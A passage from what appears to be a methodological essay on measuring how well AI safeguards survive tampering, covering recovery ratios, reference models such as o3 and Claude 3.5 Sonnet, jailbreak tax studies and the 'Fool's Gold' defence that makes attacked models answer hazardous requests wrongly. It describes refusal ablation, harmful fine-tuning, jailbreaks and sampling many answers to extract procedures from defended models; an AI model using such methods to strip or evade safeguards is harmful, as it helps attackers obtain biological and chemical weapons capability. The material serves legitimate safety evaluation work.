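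If more than one helpful-only version passes these checks, the highest-scoring one is usually the best reference, since the common faults all lower the score. But choosing the highest score also favours versions that scored well by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the version and the other half to calculate B, S and T.

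## Using a different model as the reference

Sometimes no available version of the tested model can supply B. For example, if a developer filtered the pretraining data and never trained an unfiltered counterpart, the model's base and helpful-only versions both lack whatever the filter removed. The evaluator can then take B from a different model that resembles the missing version.

Evaluators also compare tampered models with other models to find out whether a release would give attackers more capability than they already have. The recovery ratio can't measure this added danger.

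### Recovery and added danger

To measure recovery, the evaluator needs a reference model as similar as possible to what the tested model would be without its safeguard. The danger added by a release should instead be measured against the most capable model that attackers can already use, even if it has little in common with the tested model. If that model scores A, the release adds T − A points. This calculation doesn't use S, because attackers care only about the capability they end up with.

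Two invented models have the same scores before and after tampering:

| Model | S | T | B (same model, no safeguard) | A (best model already available) | Recovery ratio | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 55% | 55% | 70% | 100% | −15 points |
| Y | 30% | 55% | 80% | 45% | 50% | +10 points |

Tampering completely undid Model X's safeguard, but attackers could already get a more capable model elsewhere. Tampering recovered half of the capability that Model Y's safeguard had suppressed, and the tampered model still beats every other available model by ten points. If the evaluator replaced B with A in the recovery formula, the result would be 63% for X and 167% for Y. Neither number measures how well the safeguard held or how much danger the release adds.

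If the best available model is also open-weight, attackers can tamper with it too, so A should be its score after an attack of similar strength.

### Comparing gpt-oss with its rivals

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is mainly about added danger. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is out. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss treats added danger as a separate question from whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger protections.

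Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to do as well as possible in biology. They compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which represented the most that an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
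|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple-choice questions on practical know-how) | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

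According to the model card, every model scored between 63% and 80% on Tacit Knowledge, below 42% on ProtocolQA and below 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

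Many of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Wallace and colleagues plot 95% bootstrap intervals and note that some are several points wide. As a rough estimate from the number of questions, the margin of error is about ±9 points for a score of 40% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions and about ±12 points for a score of 30% on TroubleshootingBench's 52. For example, the one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means little, because o3 came first on that test in the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss.

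The significant lead on TroubleshootingBench is harder to interpret. With 52 questions, two scores near 30% must differ by about 18 points for the difference to be significant, or by about 12 if the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. Either gpt-oss led by a wide margin, or the intervals reflect only how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question.

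The intervals for the cybersecurity tests are of that narrower kind. Wallace and colleagues resampled the attempts at each challenge but kept the set of challenges fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about whether other challenges would have given the same result. They also labeled the intervals 95%, but they used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give a 90% interval.

In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison model. A version of gpt-oss trained on hacking challenges scored three points below o3 on the professional-level ones. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, so no recovery ratio can be calculated for those tests. Since no other open-weight model was tested on cybersecurity, OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss does not significantly advance what open-weight models can do applies only to biology.

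### Rivals without the extra training

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss additional biology training but did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that this understates the other models' worst-case capabilities. They did use jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past those models' refusals, so the scores mainly leave out any gains from extra training and browsing.

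This makes A too low and T − A too high. For OpenAI's purpose, the error is on the cautious side, because if gpt-oss adds little even when its rivals are at a disadvantage, it would probably add less if they had all received the same training. The closest to an equal comparison is between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the three unmodified rivals. In that comparison, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

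The same scores would be misleading in other uses because they underestimate how dangerous the three rivals are. An evaluator who used one of them as B would overestimate recovery.

In the study's ICLR 2026 abstract, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. This is a judgement about T − A in August 2025, and it could be true even if gpt-oss's refusal training failed completely under attack.

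Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on added danger alone. If each of ten releases adds three points to the best available score, that score rises by 30 points even though no single release looks important. An evaluator therefore also needs a fixed standard of danger.

OpenAI used o3 partly for this purpose. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scores lower than o3 should be below High too. How reassuring this is depends on how far below the threshold o3 was. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, describes o3 as close to High. o3 had passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds in advance, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement,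 and OpenAI had to approve the published review. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how far that puts it from the High threshold.

### The o4-mini comparison

Wallace and colleagues also used a different model as a stand-in for a missing version of gpt-oss, one trained without the reduction that roughly halved several biology datasets. They used o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data had not gone through that reduction. They gave it the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and compared the two on general and biology tests.

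Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models scored about the same. They concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

This conclusion requires an assumption that they could not check, namely that the two models would also have scored about the same if gpt-oss had seen all the biology text. Their evidence is that the models do equally well on general tests. That is true of reasoning tests but not of tests of factual knowledge, as scores published by OpenAI show:

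| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 29.8% | 35.6% |

SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions, so a gap of 6.6 points is far too large to be noise. OpenAI says in the model card that it expected this, because smaller models know less about the world.

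The difference in factual knowledge doesn't by itself undermine the conclusion. A model that knows fewer facts should also do worse at biology, which would make the data reduction seem to lower biology scores more than it did. If the data reduction had a real effect despite the similar scores, something else must have raised gpt-oss's biology scores or lowered o4-mini's.

Browsing could have affected the results. According to the model card, both models had a browser for the long-form biology questions, so they could look up what they had never learned. The choice of tests matters too, because finding the mistake in a lab procedure may require more reasoning than recall, and the two models reason about equally well. They were also trained differently after pretraining, which could have helped either of them.

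A moderate effect would also have been easy to miss. On a 108-question test like ProtocolQA, the difference between two scores near 40% has a margin of error of about ±13 points, or about ±9 if the results are moderately correlated. The strong filter in the controlled comparison by O'Brien and colleagues lowered biology scores by 13 points, so even an effect of that size might have been barely detectable on a single test.

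OpenAI's reduction was far milder than that filter, so there is little reason to expect such a large effect from it. If 200 documents mention a fact, dropping about half of them at random still leaves about 100, which may be plenty for a large model to learn it.

OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's data, but the comparison with o4-mini probably provides little evidence about the filter's effect. The filter came from an earlier model, GPT-4o, so o4-mini's data may well have gone through it too. Wallace and colleagues nonetheless describe the result at one point as a finding about filtering. They list as a limitation that training gpt-oss on the removed documents might increase its capability further.

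The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that halving some biology datasets did not greatly lower scores on tests that depend mostly on reasoning. It is not good evidence about the effect of removing hazardous text altogether.

Wallace and colleagues describe gpt-oss's biology results as "not off trend", but two models are not enough to establish a trend. An evaluator could do better by collecting general and biology scores for perhaps ten models with unfiltered training data, fitting a line, and measuring how far the filtered model falls below it. The scatter of the ten models around the line would show how large an effect must be for this method to detect it. If they typically fall five points from the line, a filter that lowers the biology score by three points will go unnoticed.

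### From Llama 3.3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, B comes from a different company's model. They scored Llama 3.3 70B on eight chemical weapons tasks before and after fine-tuning, and used an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference. On average, fine-tuning closed 38.8% of the gap between the two models.

The starting model was an ablated copy of Llama that was meant never to refuse, and Kaunismaa and colleagues had also bypassed Claude's safeguards. The 38.8% therefore reflects ability almost entirely. If they had started from the ordinary Llama, refusals would have lowered S, and the ratio would have counted removing those refusals as progress towards Claude.

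This result uses the same formula as the recovery ratio, but "recovery" is the wrong word for it because, as far as anyone knows, Llama 3.3 never had the missing chemistry ability. "Share of the gap closed" would be more accurate, as long as the report names the reference model.

The percentages for different starting models are also hard to compare, because the same gain closes a smaller share of a larger gap. Fine-tuning closed 24.7% of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B and 38.8% for the much larger Llama, but the smaller model probably had a larger gap to close. For example, if Claude scored 4.0 on the eight-point scale and the small and large Llamas started at 0.8 and 2.0, both Llamas would have gained about 0.8 points.

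The result also depends on the grading method. When Kaunismaa and colleagues counted technical keywords instead of comparing the quality of answers, the figure for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 38.8% to 61.5%.

### How to match models

Two separately trained models can't be matched perfectly, but an evaluator who has to substitute a different model for a missing version can at least rule out the candidates that differ most from that version.

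The evaluator should start by comparing the candidates' general ability on several tests outside the hazardous subject. The o4-mini comparison shows why these tests should cover factual recall as well as reasoning. The safeguard must also be unlikely to have affected the scores. If unlearning damaged a model's general ability, matching on its damaged scores would select too weak a reference and make the recovery ratio too high.

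Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the evaluator should compare both total and active parameters. The active parameters largely determine how much computation goes into each token, while the total probably has more influence on how many facts the model can store. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* reports that DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. The active number for gpt-oss-120b is 5.1 billion. R1 is about seven times as large in active parameters and between five and six times as large in total.

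Larger models also tend to be more capable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, scored R1-0528 at 59 and Qwen3 235B at 64 on general intelligence, with gpt-oss-120b behind both (quoted in Willison, 2025). Neither model would therefore be a good stand-in for an unfiltered gpt-oss. The difference in capability didn't matter for OpenAI's question about added danger, since attackers can use a large model as well as a small one.

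Training computation is a useful check on whether two models are comparable, when developers publish it. Training gpt-oss-120b, for example, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Chip-hours depend on how efficiently the developer used the chips, so training tokens multiplied by active parameters is a better basis for comparison. Even two models for which this product is the same can have been trained on very different amounts of biology.

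The test conditions are easier to control than the models. All the models should have the same tools, the same limits on browsing and a comparable amount of time to reason. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. To estimate what R1 could do with a browser, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product they believed to be a version of R1 with browsing. This was a reasonable substitute, but the score also reflected any changes Perplexity had made to the model.

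Some tests don't suit every model. SecureBio's virology test normally includes images, which gpt-oss cannot read, so Wallace and colleagues gave all the models only the 101 questions that work without them. OpenAI also reran every model on ProtocolQA after finding that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance. A reference model's score from before such a correction is not comparable with a tampered model's score from after it.

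Where possible, the reference should also go through a matched attack. Answer length can also affect grades, because longer answers have more room for the details that graders reward. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore added instructions about length to their prompts and excluded answers that were much too long or too short.

Another risk is that one of the models has already trained on the test. The biology training for gpt-oss included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so a WMDP score for that version would be nearly meaningless as a measure of hazardous knowledge. The effect of any leaked test questions in the pretraining data partly cancels out if the reference is a pre-safeguard checkpoint, which has seen the same data as the tested model, but not if it is a different model.

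If several models pass these checks, the evaluator should use all of them. Suppose that S = 30%, T = 55% and three equally good stand-ins score 60%, 65% and 75%. The recovery ratios are then 83%, 71% and 56%. This spread comes from not knowing what the missing version would have scored, and testing the models on more questions won't reduce it.

### How references age

The best available model can change during a study. OpenAI at first mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This raised A without changing the capability of gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss added less danger than it would have a few weeks earlier.

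A can also rise without a new open-weight release, because people find better ways to train the old ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.3 70B on newer data and closed 71.1% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up from 38.8%. An estimate of what attackers can already do should therefore include old models trained with current methods.

Updating the reference makes sense when measuring added danger but not when measuring recovery. If S = 30%, T = 55% and a well-matched stand-in scores 65%, recovery is 71%. Replacing the stand-in with a newer model that scores 80% lowers recovery to 50%, although neither the tampered model nor its safeguard has changed. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference even when they used data from newer models, so their 38.8% and 71.1% are comparable. If closed models improve faster than open-weight ones, a ratio that always uses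 the latest closed model will make tampering look less and less effective.

Human baselines become outdated in a different way, because the expert score stays the same while models surpass it. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that models went from below expert level to above it on several biology tests within two years. Once every model scores above the expert baseline, comparing models with it no longer shows which are more dangerous.

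Recent closed models have become harder to use as references because they refuse so many questions. In 2026, SecureBio ran an unreleased model on the four biology tests it had used for gpt-oss. On two of them, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored it, and only after SecureBio corrected for refusals. Those two models had refused 35% to 90% of the questions but scored higher on the ones they answered.

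A correction like this is better than counting every refusal as a wrong answer, but it leaves fewer questions to score. If a model refuses 90% of a 200-question test and gets 60% of the remaining 20 questions right, the margin of error on its score is about ±21 points. The questions it answers may also differ in difficulty from the ones it refuses. The evaluator should at least score the tampered model on the same questions that the refusing model answered.

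The correction has even fewer answers to use on openly hazardous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, and the models that refuse most reliably turn down more than 90%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol answered all the remaining prompts perfectly, it would score only 34%. Some of these refusals come from systems around the model, which outsiders cannot remove. OpenAI could avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only o3, but an outside evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's published scores.

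An open-weight reference has a practical advantage over a closed one because the evaluator can keep a copy and score it again when a better test or a stronger attack appears. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time.

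## Separating regained knowledge from regained willingness

Whichever model supplies the reference score, a tampered model's score can rise because it answers questions it used to refuse or because it gets more of its answers right. Undoing refusal training should mainly increase the number of answers, while undoing unlearning should mainly increase their accuracy. The recovery ratio combines both effects, so a developer can't tell from it alone which safeguard failed or whether the released model had the knowledge all along.

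### Compliance times accuracy

When a test counts refusals as wrong answers, the overall score is the compliance rate multiplied by the accuracy among answered questions:

right answers / all questions = (answered questions / all questions) × (right answers / answered questions)

Take two invented models and a test of 100 questions. The reference model answers 95 of them and gets 57 right.

| | Questions answered | Right answers | Accuracy among answered |
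|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Model A before tampering | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Model A after tampering | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| Model B before tampering | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| Model B after tampering | 90 | 54 | 60% |

Model A's recovery ratio is (54 − 6) / (57 − 6), or 94%, and Model B's is (54 − 27) / (57 − 27), or 90%. The ratios are close and the final scores are identical, but the attacks had different effects. Model A got 60% of the questions it answered right both before and after the attack, so the attack restored only its willingness to answer. Model B answered 90 questions both times, so its whole gain came from higher accuracy.

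The evaluator can also calculate a recovery ratio for each factor. Model A closed 80 of the 85 points between its compliance rate and the reference's, or 94%. Its accuracy ratio is undefined because there was no gap in accuracy to close. Model B's accuracy recovered completely, and its overall ratio is 90% rather than 100% only because it still answers five fewer questions than the reference.

The split is less clear when both compliance and accuracy change. Suppose Model C has both refusal training and unlearning. Out of 100 questions, it answers 20 and gets 6 right before tampering, then answers 90 and gets 54 right afterwards, a gain of 48 points. If compliance rose first, with accuracy on answered questions still at 30%, the score would go from 6% to 27%, and better accuracy would account for the other 27 points. If accuracy rose first, the score would go from 6% to only 12%, and compliance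 would account for the other 42 points. Accuracy therefore contributes between 6 and 27 points, depending on the order.

One convention is to average the two orders, which is equivalent to multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other. This attributes 31.5 points to compliance and 16.5 to accuracy. But no measurement can show that this split is correct, so it is safer to report both factors before and after the attack.

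Accuracy is also hard to estimate when a model answers few questions. Model A's accuracy before tampering comes from ten answers, so its margin of error is about ±30 points, and in a real test this would be weak evidence that accuracy stayed at 60%. Narrowing the margin to ±10 points takes about 92 answers, which would require a test of roughly 920 questions if the model refuses nine in ten.

### Which questions the model answers

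A larger sample doesn't help if the model answers only the easier questions. This is likely in tests of hazardous knowledge, because the questions that sound most dangerous are often the most specialised.

Suppose a test has 40 questions that sound harmless and 60 that sound dangerous, and a model has the knowledge to answer 32 of the first group and 24 of the second correctly. As released, it answers only the harmless-sounding questions and gets 80% of them right. After tampering, it answers all 100 and gets 56 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers falls by 24 percentage points, which looks like damage from the tampering even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

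A real recovery could also produce the same figures. If unlearning had left the released model with only 6 of the 60 dangerous answers, and the attack had brought back the other 18, the evaluator would still see 80% before and 56% after. The released model refused those questions, so its responses don't show whether it knew the answers.

An evaluator can show how much is unknown by calculating the lowest and highest scores the model could have reached if it had answered every question. In this example, the range is 32% to 92%. For Model A before tampering, it is 6% to 96%, which rules out almost no possible scores.

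The simpler of the two main remedies is to compare the models only on questions that all of them answered. In the example, the model gets 32 of the 40 harmless-sounding questions right both before and after the attack, so the apparent damage disappears. But this comparison leaves out the 60 dangerous-sounding questions, which matter most to the evaluator.

The other remedy is likelihood scoring, which ignores refusals and records an answer from every model to every question, so the compliance rate no longer affects S, T or B. However, it doesn't test whether the model can write a correct answer.

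Likelihood scoring may also be less reliable for a model that is about to refuse, because nearly all the probability goes to the first word of the refusal and the four answer letters share the rest. The ranking of the letters may still reflect the model's knowledge, but refusal training could have disturbed it. WMDP provides little evidence on whether this happens, because models rarely refuse its questions.

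### Llama 3 from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and compliance separately in the Llama 3 family. They used likelihood scoring on the WMDP biology questions to measure knowledge, and their own open-ended biology requests to measure compliance. In the table, "fine-tuned" means trained on their 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance: released | Compliance: ablated | Compliance: fine-tuned | WMDP biology: released | WMDP biology: ablated | WMDP biology: fine-tuned |
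|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 67% | 58% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 85% | 70% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 98% | 73% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | 100% | 81% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 99% | 78% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3% | not available | 80% | 85% | not available | 85% |

As released, only the two 70B models complied with more than 5% of the requests. After tampering, the larger ablated models complied with 98% to 100% of them, more than the 95% reported in Dombrowski and colleagues' summary.

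Accuracy on WMDP never moved by more than one point, which matches Model A's pattern. Refusal training had kept the models from answering dangerous requests but had not removed the knowledge that WMDP measures. This isn't surprising, since Meta had not tried to make these models unlearn anything, but it means their low scores on open-ended requests did not show that they lacked the knowledge.

Harmless data had a similar effect. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples with safe replies, including some refusals, raised its compliance from 0% to 86%, more than the 51 harmful examples did. Its WMDP score stayed at 73%.

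The small Qwen2.5 models show that tampering can also lower both willingness and knowledge. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, so there was little refusal to undo. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, it complied with 51%, and its WMDP score dropped from 51% to 45%.

### Multiplying scores from two sets of questions

Dombrowski and colleagues then multiply each model's compliance rate by its WMDP accuracy. For the fine-tuned models, the product rises from 33% at 1 billion parameters to 68% at 405 billion, while for the released versions of the same two models it is 3% or less. They conclude that the gap between released and fine-tuned models widens with size. Compliance after fine-tuning rises from 58% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 85%, so about half of the widening comes from the larger model's greater knowledge and the rest from the fine-tuning attack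 working better on it.

This product only approximates the overall score, because its two factors come from different questions. Its accuracy factor is measured on a separate set of mostly harmless questions, while the exact formula uses accuracy on only the questions that the model answered.

The approximation can fail even if the two sets are equally hard. Let c be the model's chance of complying with a request and a its chance of answering correctly if it complies. Then, across all requests,

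average of (c × a) = (average of c) × (average of a) + covariance of c and a

Multiplying a model's average compliance rate by its average accuracy leaves out the covariance between them, which is positive when the model complies more often with the requests it is better at. Suppose a model complies with 90% of mild requests and would get 80% of those right, but complies with only 10% of severe requests and would get 20% of those right. If there are equally many of each, it answers 37% of all requests correctly, but multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50%, or 25%.

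After an attack that makes the model comply with everything, the covariance is zero and both methods give 50%. The true gain is 13 points, but the product gives 25. The error doesn't cancel between the two measurements because tampering changes the relationship between willingness and ability.

Choosing the right option on WMDP is easier than writing a correct answer, and WMDP scores didn't reflect the loss of answer quality that fine-tuning caused in these models. Guessing also inflates the product, because a model that knows nothing about biology but complies with every request would score 25% by choosing among four options at random.

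A better design would measure both factors with the same questions, for example by asking WMDP questions in open-ended form and counting refusals, wrong answers and right answers separately. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the project, describes the biology requests as rephrased WMDP questions, which would come close to this design. But the full paper describes newly generated questions, and the published set has no answers to grade against.

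### The zero for gpt-oss

OpenAI's Gryphon Free Response test uses the same questions to measure how often a model complies and how accurate its answers are when it does, since a grader marks each long answer against a detailed rubric. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because its compliance rate was zero, so its accuracy among answered questions is undefined.

The released model scored zero, and after OpenAI's biology training it scored above the expert baseline. The score of the helpful-only version that Wallace and colleagues made roughly divides this gain into two parts. The rise from zero to the helpful-only score measures willingness, and any further rise in the biology-trained version comes from the extra training and the browser.

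As with Model C, the split depends on the order of the two steps. If the biology training had come first and left the refusals in place, the score would have stayed at zero until the refusals were removed, and the whole improvement would have appeared at that step. Removing the refusals first is more useful here because it shows how much an attacker gains from that step alone, which takes few resources.

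The released model refused often on only one of the study's four main biology tests, Gryphon. Its scores on the other three already reflected mostly ability, so averaging the gains across all four tests would mix a large change in willingness with smaller changes in skill.

### Models trained to refuse harmless questions

Separating the factors would be much easier if the evaluator knew how well a refusing model could have answered. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made this measurable by making models refuse harmless questions. They first recorded how accurately several Llama 3.1 models answered questions on biology and school mathematics. They then instructed or fine-tuned the models to refuse all questions on a subject, bypassed the refusals in eight ways, and compared the new accuracy with the original.

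Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / original accuracy

Most of the eight attacks were jailbreaks, but one was fine-tuning. Some jailbreaks barely reduced the models' accuracy. The worst cut accuracy on mathematics by 92%, which would take Llama 3.1 70B from solving 94% of problems to about 8%. The models answered, often with full working, but the answers were wrong.

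The refusal training itself did not cause the loss of accuracy, since the models scored about as well as before on unrelated subjects and the most direct attacks restored nearly all of the original accuracy. An attack's success at getting answers also poorly predicted their quality, because attacks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

Without special training, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of the mathematics problems that Nikolić and colleagues had reworded to mention bombs or drug trafficking. For comparison, they also wrote equally unusual but harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. Two jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the dangerous-sounding problems, and jailbreaking lowered accuracy by up to 26%. If both figures applied to the same jailbreak, an attacker would get about 73% of the original score (0.99 × 0.74), but a measure of compliance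 alone would show almost complete success.

Fine-tuning, the only one of the eight attacks that counts as tampering, caused little or no loss of accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues did find a drop in answer quality, possibly because their training data was different. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers in the refused subject, whereas the sample replies published from the 51 harmful examples agree to help and then ask the user for more information. The result from Nikolić and colleagues shows only that fine-tuning can restore willingness without reducing accuracy.

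The tax also has a selection problem, because it compares accuracy on the answered questions with the original accuracy on all of them. One jailbreak succeeded on fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions, so accuracy after that jailbreak was measured on fewer than 200 of the 1,000. If those questions were easier than average, the true loss was larger than the tax indicates. The original model in this design answered every question, so the comparison can easily be corrected by using its accuracy on the same questions.

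### How much ability newer models keep

The models in that study date from 2024. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported much smaller losses for Anthropic's strongest models at the time. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five science tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

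Three of the five tests show the pattern. Each cell gives the normal score and then the average score under the jailbreaks.

| Model | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
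| Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests the average is about 3.5%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the jailbreak tax from 2025. Zhu and colleagues divide the number of right answers by the total number of questions, so a refusal or an unreadable answer counts as a loss of accuracy, which should make their losses larger. But they also report the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, which makes the losses smaller. The comparison between Haiku and Opus is more reliable because both went through the same procedure.

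The two studies differ on whether stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference, since 19 of the 28 in the later study disguise the request in some kind of code. In a check of GPQA transcripts, models that decoded the question also tended to answer it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of Haiku's loss may therefore come from failing to understand the question rather than from unwillingness or lack of knowledge.

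Losses were also larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. In a preliminary experiment, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on 30 biology research tasks with tools. An evaluator who uses only WMDP to check for lost ability could easily miss a loss on longer tasks.

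Zhu and colleagues studied closed models and jailbreaks, not tampering, and they assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Their results still matter when an evaluator has to jailbreak a closed model to get a reference score. Suppose S = 0, T = 45%, and the reference would score 60% if it answered without refusing, so the recovery ratio should be 75%. If jailbreaking reduces the reference's accuracy by 7.7%, B falls to 55.4% and the ratio rises to 81%. With Haiku's 33.1% loss, the ratio would be 112%.

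### Willing but wrong

A developer can also make inaccurate answers part of the safeguard. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained open-weight models to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has removed their refusals. The training is meant to make these answers too unreliable to act on, not to prevent the removal of refusals.

Russinovich tested eight models on hazardous chemistry and biology requests that they had not seen in training. A language model checked each answer for a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail as written. For the control, he removed the refusals from each original model, which did not have the defence, and checked its answers in the same way.

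The table gives results for five of the models. The recovery ratio in the last column is a rough calculation. It sets S to zero because the released models refuse nearly all such requests, uses the attacked original as the reference, and counts every answer without a fatal flaw as good.

| Model | Fatal flaws with the defence | Fatal flaws in the undefended control | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
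| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% | 12% |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% | 13.6% | 92% |

The control makes the biggest difference for gpt-oss-20b. With the defence, 73% of its answers had fatal flaws, but so did 45% without it, so the first figure alone would overstate the defence's effect. Seven of the eight models, all except Qwen3.5-9B, met Russinovich's criteria. Across those seven, 51% to 90% of answers had fatal flaws, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the controls.

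Several common measures would miss this defence. A classifier that checks only for compliance rates attacks on the defended models as about 100% successful. WMDP scores don't fall, because the models still recognise the right options. Multiplying compliance by WMDP accuracy would therefore suggest that an attacker had regained the full capability, even for Qwen3-14B, where nine answers in ten had a fatal flaw.

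Grading written answers doesn't necessarily separate regained knowledge from regained willingness. On a set of StrongREJECT requests, an automated grader gave the attacked Qwen3-14B an average of 0.74 out of 1 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Of the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% of those given with the defence had fatal flaws, compared with 38% of those given without it. Another test gives credit when an answer covers the expected points. Russinovich falsified details in 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost credit.

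The defended models still have the knowledge. When the released Qwen3-14B was jailbroken with its weights unchanged, only 19% of its answers had fatal flaws, about the same as for the original model. Combining 64 answers to the same request also recovered some correct procedures from the attacked models. In tests of 24 requests per model, the combined result was fully usable for 8% of requests to Qwen3-14B and 63% of those to Qwen3.5-27B. A recovery ratio based on single answers therefore greatly understates what a patient attacker could get from Qwen3.5-27B.

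Further training on outside material can also reduce the flaws, but some of that improvement comes from new knowledge. In one such experiment, 38% of the defended Qwen3-14B's details were correct, the same share as for an undefended copy given the same training.

These figures depend heavily on what one language model judges to be a fatal flaw, and an answer with no fatal flaw may still be incomplete. The differences from the controls are more trustworthy than the absolute rates because the same model graded the controls too.

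When a tampered model shows high compliance and a steady WMDP score but writes poor answers, it may be deceptive or damaged. Harmless questions that need written answers can help an evaluator tell which. The Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned did worse on ordinary trivia, so the attack had damaged them generally. The models in *Fool's Gold* mostly keep their accuracy on harmless laboratory questions after an attack, losing about three percentage points on average. If a tampered model writes good answers about ordinary laboratory work and bad ones about pathogens, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator should then sample each hazardous question many times before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

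## When the reference model shapes the grading

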